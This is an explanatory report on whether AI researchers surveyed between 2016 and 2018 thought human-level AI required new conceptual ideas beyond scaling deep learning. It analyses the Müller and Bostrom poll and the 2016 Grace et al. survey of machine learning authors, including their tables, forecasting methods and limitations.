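# What AI researchers said in 2016 to 2018 about whether human-level AI needed new ideas

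## The question and its setting in 2016

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental work. Nobody had built it by 2016, and AI researchers disagreed about what it would take. Some thought existing methods would get there with larger models, more data and more computing power. Others thought it would first take a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea about how to build or train AI systems. Between 2016 and 2018, several academics and journalists published surveys and interviews in which researchers touched on this disagreement. The evidence is incomplete because most of the questioners wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. Only the writer Martin Ford, for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), asked everyone he interviewed about the obstacles to it.

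### Deep learning

"The methods of the day" meant mainly deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the layer above. When the input is a photograph, the bottom layer receives an array of pixel values and the top layer outputs a list of scores.

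LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the method, explained the training procedure in a review for the journal *Nature*. Suppose an engineer wants a network that can tell houses, cars, people and pets apart. She collects a large set of photographs and labels each one with its category. The network gives each photograph a score for every category, but before training these scores are useless. The training program runs a few photographs through the network, measures the error *E* (the distance between the scores and the right answers), and works out for each weight *w* how much *E* would change if *w* rose slightly. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small positive number, so every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer,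 from the output back to the input. The program repeats these steps until the average error stops falling. The engineer then tests the network on photographs from outside the training set. In 2015 a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples.

Earlier systems needed specialists to decide by hand which features of an image mattered. This is hard to do well because two photographs of a Samoyed (a wolf-like white dog) in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose look almost alike. A deep network learns its own features. The first layer typically picks out edges, the next one arrangements of edges, and higher layers the parts of familiar objects. LeCun and colleagues argued that because the method needs so little hand engineering, it can easily take advantage of more computation and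 data. Improving a known kind of model by enlarging it and using more computation and data is called scaling. They also expected new algorithms and architectures to speed up progress.

Ford estimated that supervised learning, which trains a program on labelled examples, accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. This takes so many attempts that engineers used it mainly for games and simulations. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and researchers had no efficient general way of doing it. Ford thought finding one would be an important step toward human-level AI.

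### What AI could and could not do

The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton's graduate students won a major image recognition contest with a deep network. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues, reports that the network nearly halved the previous best error rate. By 2016, such networks were approaching human accuracy on some object recognition benchmarks, and the leading speech recognition systems consisted entirely of neural networks. A single algorithm had learned to play many simple video games at or above human level using only the pixels and the score. Deep learning also powered translation services and AlphaGo, the program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo combined deep networks with tree search, an older technique that works through possible sequences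 of moves.

AI was much weaker at open-ended language. Programs could sort texts by topic or answer simple questions, but respondents to the period's largest survey of AI specialists, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), estimated that translation as good as an untrained bilingual's was about eight years away. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the AI researcher Walsh (2017) named common sense reasoning, natural language understanding and the physical handling of objects as areas where AI still struggled.

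Another gap was that a child can learn a concept from a few examples, whereas a supervised network might need millions labelled by people. Lake and colleagues argued that this was because networks mostly learned to recognise patterns, while people build causal models of the world and reuse them in new situations. A committed believer in deep learning could instead conclude that the networks were too small.

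### Human-level AI, HLMI and AGI

The goal had several names. Most of the researchers interviewed spoke of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Ford treated as roughly synonymous with human-level AI. But a World Economic Forum article (2018) described human-level AI as the last stage before true AGI "or the same thing, depending on who you ask".

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided both "human-level intelligence", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and "artificial general intelligence", which they feared would tie their questionnaire to one camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They later conceded that perhaps they should have specified what "most" meant. Walsh kept their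 definition. Grace and colleagues kept the name but set a stricter standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used none of these labels with their respondents. They asked when AI would be able to do 50, 90 or 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For the two higher thresholds, they asked separately about narrow systems working collectively and about a single, broadly capable system. In the IEEE Spectrum feature *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the target was computers "as capable as the brain", and the roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the question to include consciousness before answering it.

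These differences affect any answer about methods. Someone could believe that the techniques of 2016 would in time produce a separate program for nearly every paid task, but that no amount of scaling those techniques would produce one system with general understanding. That person would say that current methods suffice under one definition but not under another.

### Three positions

The answers fall roughly into three positions. The example under each is invented.

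1. Current methods suffice. "We already have the recipe. Build a network a thousand times larger, find the data and the machines to train it, and most of these gaps will close."
2. New ideas are needed within neural networks. "It will be a neural network, but nobody knows how to train it yet. Someone has to work out how a network can learn by watching the world, without a person labelling everything."
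3. Another approach is needed beside or instead of neural networks. "Networks are fine for perception. Reasoning takes explicit rules and symbols, and you won't get those by adding layers."

The last speaker is asking for symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules, as in logic. A hybrid system combines it with neural networks. Others in this camp wanted causal or probabilistic models, and Ford said they generally saw deep learning as "one tool in the toolbox".

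The second and third positions overlap, because some systems could reasonably be classed as either deep learning or hybrids. Lake and colleagues proposed combining neural networks with structured models of physics, psychology and cause and effect, which sounds like a hybrid. But they also allowed that engineers might build such structure into future networks, or that the networks might learn it from earlier tasks. They pointed to recent networks that contained versions of working memory and attention, ideas from classic psychology and computer science that many had thought incompatible with neural networks.

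"New ideas are needed" has a worse problem, because the ideas can range from small techniques to changes of approach. The rectified linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, was a small idea. Engineers used it to replace the smoother functions used in neural networks for decades, and LeCun and colleagues reported that many-layered networks typically learned much faster with it. It was new and useful but didn't change the overall approach, and researchers present similar techniques at machine learning conferences every year. The shift from hand-designed features to learned ones was a change of approach, and it took far longer. Several groups independently discovered backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, but most machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s, and the field widely adopted the method only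 after 2012.

A researcher who says "we need new ideas" may expect a few more improvements like the rectified linear unit, and so disagree only slightly with the first position. Or the researcher may think the field has to start over with a different approach. A researcher may also say new ideas are needed because present methods would work only with more computing power than anyone could ever buy.

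Experts have been wrong before about what neural networks needed. In the late 1990s many thought that training would get stuck at poor settings of the weights that no small change could improve, but with large networks this rarely happened. Around 2006 researchers revived the field with pre-training, a way of preparing a network layer by layer on unlabelled data. It looked essential but turned out to matter only where data were scarce. Ilya Sutskever, later known for his work at OpenAI, was a doctoral student when pre-training was most popular. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Unsupervised Learning, Attention, and Other Mysteries*, he recalled realising that anyone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed". That is an early statement of faith in scaling, though he was talking about training neural networks and made no claim there about human-level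 AI.

### Why the answer matters for forecasts

If scaling is enough, a forecaster can use budgets and hardware prices to forecast human-level AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, reasoned this way in IEEE Spectrum. He said computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years, so cheap devices with the raw power of a human brain would arrive "soon". In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported a steeper trend: the computation used to train a series of milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their respondents how likely this trend was to continue.

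Training compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows about elevenfold a year and roughly 145,000-fold in five years. Falling prices, at Schmidhuber's rate, would supply a factor of ten over those five years. Higher spending would have to supply the rest, so a training run that cost one million dollars at the start would cost over 14 billion dollars at the end. People can disagree about whether anyone would pay that much, but they can look up the relevant figures.

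Forecasters must still decide how much computing is enough. Nick Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the human cortex might perform 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Schmidhuber's upper limit for all human brains together works out to 10<sup>20</sup> per brain. The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest, a difference of twenty years at Schmidhuber's rate.

The arrival of a particular idea can't be extrapolated from a curve the way hardware progress can. Bostrom expected hardware to reach rough equivalence with the brain before too long, but called the advance of algorithms "harder to predict". Grace and colleagues partly answered this worry. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that over longer periods progress in fields such as genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, as have some trends in AI performance. Their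 argument works well if human-level AI needs a long series of modest techniques, since the trend already includes a steady supply of those, but it is much weaker if human-level AI depends on one or two changes of approach.

A researcher's predicted date for human-level AI is not a reliable guide to their view of methods. Müller and Bostrom looked for a link between the two and found no relevant correlation. A researcher may give a late date because they doubt deep learning, but they may equally have a demanding definition of human-level AI or expect low future budgets.

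### The records

The evidence a record can provide about methods depends on the question asked. In the table, "direct" means the questioner asked what stood between current AI and human-level AI. "Indirect" means the questioner asked about something related, such as the effect of more computing power. "Volunteered" means views on methods came up in answers to other questions.

The survey by Grace and colleagues was the largest of AI specialists, but none of its listed question types covered whether current methods would be enough for human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each participant received only a random subset of the questions, so any single result is usually based on fewer people than the total. Walsh asked for dates and for judgements on which occupations machines might take over.

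David Beyer interviewed ten machine learning practitioners for O'Reilly's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2016), though he had already put the Sutskever conversation online in August 2015 (Beyer 2015). Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of deep learning, interviewed other specialists for his series *AI Heroes*. The series includes eight conversations dated from August 2017 to September 2018, and a ninth with Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

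| Record | Asked | Published | Respondents | Question about methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2016 (short version 2014) | 170 | Indirect |
| O'Reilly (Beyer's interviews) | 2015, at least in part | 2016 | 10 | Volunteered |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2017 | 352 | Indirect |
| Walsh | 2017 | 2017 | 301 experts, 548 non-experts | None |
| IEEE Spectrum | By June 2017 | 2017 | 10 | Mostly volunteered |
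| *AI Heroes* (Ng's interviews) | By September 2018 | 2017–2018 | 9 | Volunteered |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2019 | 164 | Indirect |
| Ford | 2018 | 2018 | 23 | Direct |

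## The Müller and Bostrom poll on which research approaches would contribute

Müller and Bostrom published their poll in 2016 but sent it out between November 2012 and May 2013, when deep learning had only just begun to win contests. In the opening question, before giving any dates, respondents ticked the research approaches they thought might do most to bring about HLMI.

### Who answered

The two philosophers invited four groups to fill in an online form.

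| Group | When asked | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI, in Oxford | About ten days after the meeting of December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
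| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones, so people in those groups knew who was writing to them. Müller and Bostrom described the Thessaloniki participants as mostly theorists who often doubted claims of easy progress. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* judged from the list of speakers that the conference was a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Most of the Oxford participants did technical work, but they also believed that AI research should return to aiming directly at general intelligence, which was a minority view in the field. The Oxford group supplied 42 percent of all replies, more than the Greek association and the most cited authors combined. Anyone who belonged to two groups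 received one invitation but counted in both, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer people.

The main discipline was computer science for 107 respondents, philosophy for 20, and psychology or cognitive science for 14. Respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

People who think HLMI is impossible or a confused idea may have been less willing to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer and got three replies. Those three did not, on the whole, expect HLMI later than the others did. But three is a very small sample, and the check covered only dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents had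 different views about methods.

### The approaches question

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI in terms of the work of most human professions, then asked respondents which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI". Respondents could select as many of the 17 options as they liked.

The form didn't explain the options it named, so the meanings below are the usual ones in the field. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a total of 169 replies, except the one for Bayesian nets. That percentage, 2.6, may be a mistake, because no whole number of replies out of 169 or 170 gives it.

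| Option | Share | Replies | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 | The study of the mind, drawing on psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 | Designs that join memory, perception, learning and reasoning in one system |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 | Procedures that researchers infer from the way brains process information |
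| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 | The family of programs that includes deep learning |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 | More computation in the same time |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 | Very large collections of text, images or other records |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 | Systems that learn and think by acting in the world through a body |
| Other methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 | Ideas that nobody has had yet |
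| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 | A detailed software copy of a biological brain |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 | Programs that improve through random variation and selection |
| Other methods currently known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 40 | Existing ideas missing from the list |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 | Symbolic AI |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 | The mathematics of the shortest program that can produce given data |
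| No method will ever contribute to this aim | 17.8% | 30 | |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 | Problem solving by many simple units, as in an ant colony |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 | Building machines that sense and move |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | Unclear | Networks that represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another |

No option won a majority. The three most popular all concern the mind or the brain, and their support did not come only from people who study those subjects. At least 44 of the 81 respondents who ticked cognitive science must have come from outside philosophy, psychology, cognitive science, biology and neuroscience, mostly from computer science, because only 37 respondents worked in those fields. Much of the support for whole brain emulation came from the AGI conferences, where 46 percent of respondents ticked it, while none of the most cited authors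 did.

The options can be combined. Cognitive science is a field of study whose findings might be used in a neural network. Hardware and datasets are resources that almost any approach can use. Algorithmic complexity theory might contribute only as a guide for thinking. Its best-known product in AI is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. According to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, running AIXI would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe can provide.

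Müller and Bostrom called their list of approaches "an eclectic mix drawn from many sources" and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They included the question to "prime" respondents to think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive, and to test whether supporters of a given approach expected HLMI sooner or later than other people.

### Reading the percentages

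The shares add up to about 474 percent, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. Respondents who ticked neural networks usually ticked other options too. One respondent might think that a big enough neural network will do everything, and tick networks, hardware and datasets. Another might want a hybrid that uses networks for vision and explicit rules for reasoning, and tick networks and logic-based systems. Both would be among the 39.6 percent who ticked neural networks, though only the first believes that current methods suffice.

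The figure is more useful as a rough upper limit on how many respondents believed that neural networks alone would lead to HLMI. Anyone who believed this would almost certainly have listed them among the approaches that might contribute most, which suggests that no more than about four in ten respondents held the belief, and probably far fewer did. The limit is inexact because the form had no box for machine learning in general, and some supporters of learning methods may have ticked something else or nothing. It also applies only to neural networks, and someone could have thought in 2012 that another existing method, such as a cognitive architecture, would be enough.

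The 32.5 percent for completely unknown methods is the closest the poll came to counting people who expected a conceptual breakthrough. The figure could be too high, because a respondent could tick the box while believing that existing methods would probably work but that something better might turn up. It could also be too low, because a respondent could be certain that a breakthrough was necessary and still leave the box empty. If she expected the idea to come from brain research, she would naturally tick "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", which could mean algorithms that neuroscientists had already found or ones they had yet to find.

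Müller and Bostrom's chapter gives only the total for each option, so it doesn't show how many people ticked both neural networks and unknown methods. That combination fits the view that networks are the right basis but still lack something. The totals allow any overlap from zero to 55 people. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous raw data on a website, where a researcher could have counted the combinations.

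Many of the 17.8 percent who chose "no method will ever contribute" were probably expressing doubt about HLMI rather than calling it impossible. When the form asked by what year HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing, respondents could tick "never" for each. Only two did so for a 10 percent chance and seven for a 50 percent chance, against 28 for a 90 percent chance. So unless they skipped the dates, nearly all of the 30 people who had ruled out every method also named a year by which HLMI would have at least a 10 percent chance of existing. The form had no option for expressing doubt. One respondent, Tom Ziemke, complained about this and wanted an answer along the lines of "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved".

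The lack of correlation between the approaches respondents ticked and their forecast dates is hard to interpret. Müller and Bostrom had wondered, for example, whether people who thought embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait. If people who ticked unknown methods had given later dates, that would have suggested they saw a missing idea as the main cause of delay. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence that they didn't, because a respondent might expect the missing idea soon, or might have ticked the box without thinking it essential. Müller and Bostrom also gave no figures for the correlations.

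### What respondents added in their own words

Respondents could add a short comment to the form, and the Thessaloniki conference series, PT-AI, published these on its website as *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Most are about definitions, dates or dangers, but a few discuss methods and give detail that a ticked box could leave out.

One anonymous respondent thought that only "automatic learning" was promising, and that it would need many decades and "new, presently unknown, methods" to mature. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories guessed instead that researchers would work out the remaining principles of the brain between 2015 and 2019 by combining or slightly improving existing algorithms, and that HLMI would follow between 2017 and 2025. Fabio Bonsignorio wrote that current approaches had "hit critical bottlenecks" because harder tasks made systems exponentially more complex. He hoped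 to overcome these bottlenecks by reverse engineering animal intelligence.

Benjamin Kuipers considered "unknown unknowns" the most important factor in judging whether and when HLMI would arrive. He compared AI with the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which seemed much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that any such system has limits. Kuipers meant that a barrier can appear where nobody expects one, though he didn't think Gödel's theorem itself stood in the way of AI. A worry about unforeseen barriers is hard to express in a list of research approaches.

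Another anonymous respondent would have preferred to describe the most probable route to HLMI by placing the listed approaches and the "major breakthroughs" on a timeline. Answers in that form would have shown who expected a breakthrough, in what area and how soon. None of the published comments mentions deep learning.

### From 2012 to 2016

A smaller poll in 2011 had found no clear favourite either. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at another Oxford conference how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the human brain. Of 32 people, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, which is not statistically different from an even split. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that respondents to a survey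 at a 2009 AGI conference had strongly favoured designs that combine several approaches. That survey had offered a longer list of specific methods, which may partly explain the difference.

A vote at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006 came closer to measuring whether people thought knowledge was missing. Participants said when they expected people to understand the mental steps of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought. According to the results that Müller and Bostrom reprinted, 5 of 89 thought people already understood enough, and 19 thought they never would. But the question was about understanding the brain, and a participant could think people didn't yet understand it well enough while also believing that engineers could reach human-level AI without that understanding.

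The 2012 poll is a poor guide to opinion in 2016 because so much changed in between. The form is dated September 2012, the year a deep network won the image recognition contest, when most of the field had yet to adopt the method. The blog Slate Star Codex made a similar point when the results of the 2016 survey came out, noting that deep learning had taken off and AlphaGo had beaten human Go champions since the earlier poll. It also complained that the poll had oversampled "weird futurist conferences".

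Had the same people answered again in 2016, more of them would probably have chosen neural networks, and perhaps hardware and datasets, since the new successes depended on all three. The change in the share for unknown methods is harder to guess. Rapid progress might have convinced some respondents that nothing was missing, but it might equally have led others to notice what the new networks still did badly, as Lake and colleagues did in 2016. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating the exact questionnaire later, which would have shown how the answers changed. They mentioned in passing in the chapter's conclusion that they knew of no compelling reason for progress to stop, "though deep new insights might be needed".

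People nevertheless kept citing the poll as evidence of current opinion. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, challenged it with his own survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of 193 fellows of the main American AI association replied that March, and that a quarter of those who replied said superintelligence would never arrive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the older poll in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* by pointing to its group of most cited authors. The argument was about when superintelligence would arrive and how dangerous AI was. Etzioni asked the fellows only when superintelligence would come, so his survey has no answers about methods to compare with those from 2012 and 2013.

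## The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

Three years after Müller and Bostrom closed their poll, Katja Grace and four colleagues sent a longer questionnaire to machine learning researchers. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Most of the questions were about dates and probabilities, but the answers to three smaller groups of questions give indirect evidence about methods.

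### Who answered

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 percent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The team left the subject of the survey out of the invitation because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to take part. The questions took about 12 minutes, and one participant in ten received $250.

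Everyone on the list had recently published at a conference about machine learning, so a specialist in symbolic AI with no paper there couldn't take part. But the respondents didn't all work on deep learning. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* lists some of their research areas, which included graphical models, Bayesian learning, robotics and planning algorithms. (AI Impacts is the research group where Grace worked, and HLAI stands for human-level AI.)

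The team also used public information to compare 406 respondents (the main text reports 352) with 399 people who hadn't replied. On average, the respondents had started their doctorates 8.6 years earlier, compared with 11.1 years for the others, and they had fewer citations. The team called these differences small. They could rule out a large bias from the characteristics they had measured, but these didn't include opinions about methods.

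### What the team asked

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the questionnaire (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI). It had seven parts:

1. When HLMI would arrive, or when machines would be able to do every occupation.
2. Whether technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI.
3. Whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity.
4. What had driven AI progress, how far the respondent's own research area had come, or why people disagreed about AI and misunderstood it.
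5. When four of the 32 milestones would become feasible.
6. How important certain risks from AI were, or how much priority society should give to safety research.
7. The respondent's background and how much they had thought about these subjects.

The number of answers suggests that each of the three topics in part four went to a random third or so of the respondents.

The team did not ask respondents whether current methods would suffice. It could have asked, for example, how likely HLMI would be by 2060 if researchers had no new ideas and only enlarged existing systems. Comparing the answers with the ordinary forecasts would have shown how much those forecasts depended on new ideas.

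Respondents could raise the subject themselves in a few places. After most groups of questions, about one in ten could use an optional box to say which considerations had been important in their answers. Those asked about disagreement could also explain why they differed from the typical researcher about when HLMI would exist. AI Impacts did not include any of these written responses on its results page.

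### What had driven progress

In one group of questions, respondents estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if an input to AI research had been roughly halved over the past decade. Each person considered three inputs chosen at random from five. There were 333 answers, which would come from 111 people if everyone answered all three questions.

| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress | Answers |
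|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in AI algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Hardware | The cost of computing falling by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 64 |
| Training data | Half as much effort put into making datasets larger and more available | 40% | 71 |
| Funding | Half as much money | 40% | 68 |
| Researcher effort | Half as much effort, for example from half as many researchers | 30% | 71 |

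The algorithms question was the closest in the survey to a question about conceptual breakthroughs. Respondents could imagine the change as "conceptual insights being half as frequent". The median answer was that this would have halved the field's progress, the same as the median for hardware. The answers suggest that new ideas were very important, but no more so than hardware.

If each input had contributed separately to progress and the contributions simply added up, halving an input would have removed half its contribution. A 50 percent loss from halving algorithms would then mean that algorithms had produced all of the decade's progress, leaving none for hardware. By this calculation, which the team didn't publish, the implied contributions are double the medians: 100 percent each for algorithms and hardware, 80 percent each for data and funding, and 60 percent for researcher effort,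 for a total of 420 percent.

The medians are also inconsistent with a field split between researchers who credited only algorithms and researchers who credited only hardware. Both groups would have said that halving the data would have made no difference, so the median for data would have been zero instead of 40 percent.

The figures make more sense if the inputs depend on one another. If progress is proportional to algorithms multiplied by hardware, halving either one halves progress, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. Deep learning fits this fairly well, because backpropagation was decades old before researchers had enough computing power and data to make full use of it. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and computers. A respondent who answered 50 percent for algorithms may therefore have thought computing power equally necessary.

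The wording may also partly explain the tie between algorithms and hardware. The team described a fivefold fall in hardware costs as about half of a twentyfold fall "on a log scale", because two successive fivefold falls make a 25-fold fall. But with the fivefold fall, researchers would have had only a quarter as much computing for their money by the end of the decade, not half as much. Some respondents may have thought of better algorithms and better AI as nearly the same thing, in which case 50 percent follows almost by definition.

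The bigger limitation is that the questions were about the past, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought human-level AI needed new ideas. Someone could have answered 50 percent for algorithms because large networks had needed new techniques to work well, and still have thought that scaling up those techniques would be enough. A respondent who thought AI needed a completely different approach could have answered 10 percent, believing that recent progress came from running an old idea on faster machines and would soon stop.

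The team asked these questions again in 2023, and the order changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that respondents now thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and halving progress in algorithms or researcher effort would have hurt it least. This fits a decade in which AI companies trained much larger models. But far more people than expected answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, so the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Some people may have misunderstood the 2016 questions too, since they were very similar.

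### Misunderstandings about AI

Another group of respondents said how much they thought people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. They could then describe the most important misunderstandings in their own words. According to AI Impacts, 118 people answered the first question and 74 of them wrote something for the second. One person sorted the written answers into categories, and another checked the sorting.

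In the most common category, 13 answers said that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress. Nine answers said that people underestimated the distance to general abilities and open-ended tasks, and 10 said that people overestimated the state of the art in some other way. Only two said that people overestimated the distance to "strong AI", roughly another name for AGI. The remaining categories included the influence of fiction and the belief that AI would be in conflict with humans. An answer could fall into several categories (the counts add up to 102), so the 13 and the nine may include some of the same people.

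The 9 answers about generality come closest to a view about methods. A researcher might have meant that the public sees a program win at Go and doesn't realise that it can do nothing else. Someone who saw this limitation in the AI of 2016 could have thought that larger networks would fix it, or that nobody yet knew how to. The 13 answers about AGI are even weaker evidence of views about methods, since AGI could be distant simply because the necessary computers will take decades to become affordable.

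None of the categories was about missing ideas. Perhaps nobody mentioned them, or perhaps whoever sorted the answers put remarks like "we don't know how to build AGI" in the "distance" category.

The proportions are also a poor guide to opinion in the field. The team asked about misunderstandings behind people's fears, and an obvious answer is that the danger is further off than people think. A researcher who believed AGI was close had less reason to think the fearful had misunderstood anything, and might have left the box empty, as 44 people did.

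### How far each research area had come

The remaining third of the respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how much progress the area had made since they started, as a fraction of the total progress needed from that point for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

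The economist Robin Hanson had suggested using such answers to forecast human-level AI. If an area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years and continues at the same average speed, the rest will take *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* years. For example, if someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 40 years. An estimate of a tenth would give 90 years.

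In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts applied this method to 107 of the 111 answers. It left out four people who said that their area had already reached human level or gone past it. The median result was 2056, or 40 years after the survey. The results varied widely with experience:

| Time in the research area | People | Median year for human-level performance |
|---|---|---|
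| Less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

The 8 people in the last row are also among the 38. Hanson had asked about 15 experts with at least 20 years in their areas similar questions, and their answers gave a median of 2392. He guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, which implies another 180 to 380 years.

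AI Impacts offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans were averaging over many slow years, or newer researchers may have overestimated the progress they had seen. The first explanation has some support, because 67 percent of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 10 percent said the first half. (A table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 65 and 11 percent.) The median respondent had been working for only six years, so many were comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The second period came after deep learning's success in image recognition.

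Respondents only had to say in which half progress was faster, so their answers don't show what caused the acceleration. New ideas, larger datasets, faster hardware and an influx of researchers could all have contributed.

The extrapolation also assumes that no obstacle will interrupt progress. Suppose a researcher thought that computer vision had covered half the distance to human level and would get stuck at 70 percent until someone had a new idea. The question was only about the distance covered, so she would answer 50 percent, and the obstacle would not affect the calculation.

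AI Impacts combined the areas by assuming that human-level AI would arrive when the median area reached human level, but it acknowledged that some areas necessary for AGI might not exist yet. It also noted that the 2016 survey didn't include knowledge representation or analogical reasoning, which Hanson's experts covered. Someone who believed that general intelligence required a missing idea could still have reported excellent progress in their own narrow area.

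### Dates for HLMI

Most respondents also forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined strictly, as covering every task. The team asked them to consider whether such machines were feasible, even if no one adopted them, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

The team asked about the timing of HLMI in two ways. For the fixed-probabilities questions, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing. For the fixed-years questions, they gave the probability that it would exist after 10, 20 or 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rose over time, then averaged the curves. The average reached 10 percent after 9 years and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061.

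Other respondents considered occupations instead of tasks. They first estimated when machines would be able to work as truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last for machines to master. Finally, they forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average curve for full automation reached a 50 percent probability only after 122 years.

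The gap of 77 years is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The medians of the original answers, before any curve fitting, show the same problem:

| Forecast | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
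| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |

The first three columns of figures come from the fixed-probabilities questions and the last from the fixed-years question. By these medians, machines would be able to do every task ten years before they could do the work of an AI researcher. When asked for the chance within 20 years, respondents gave a median a thousand times higher for HLMI than for full automation of labor.

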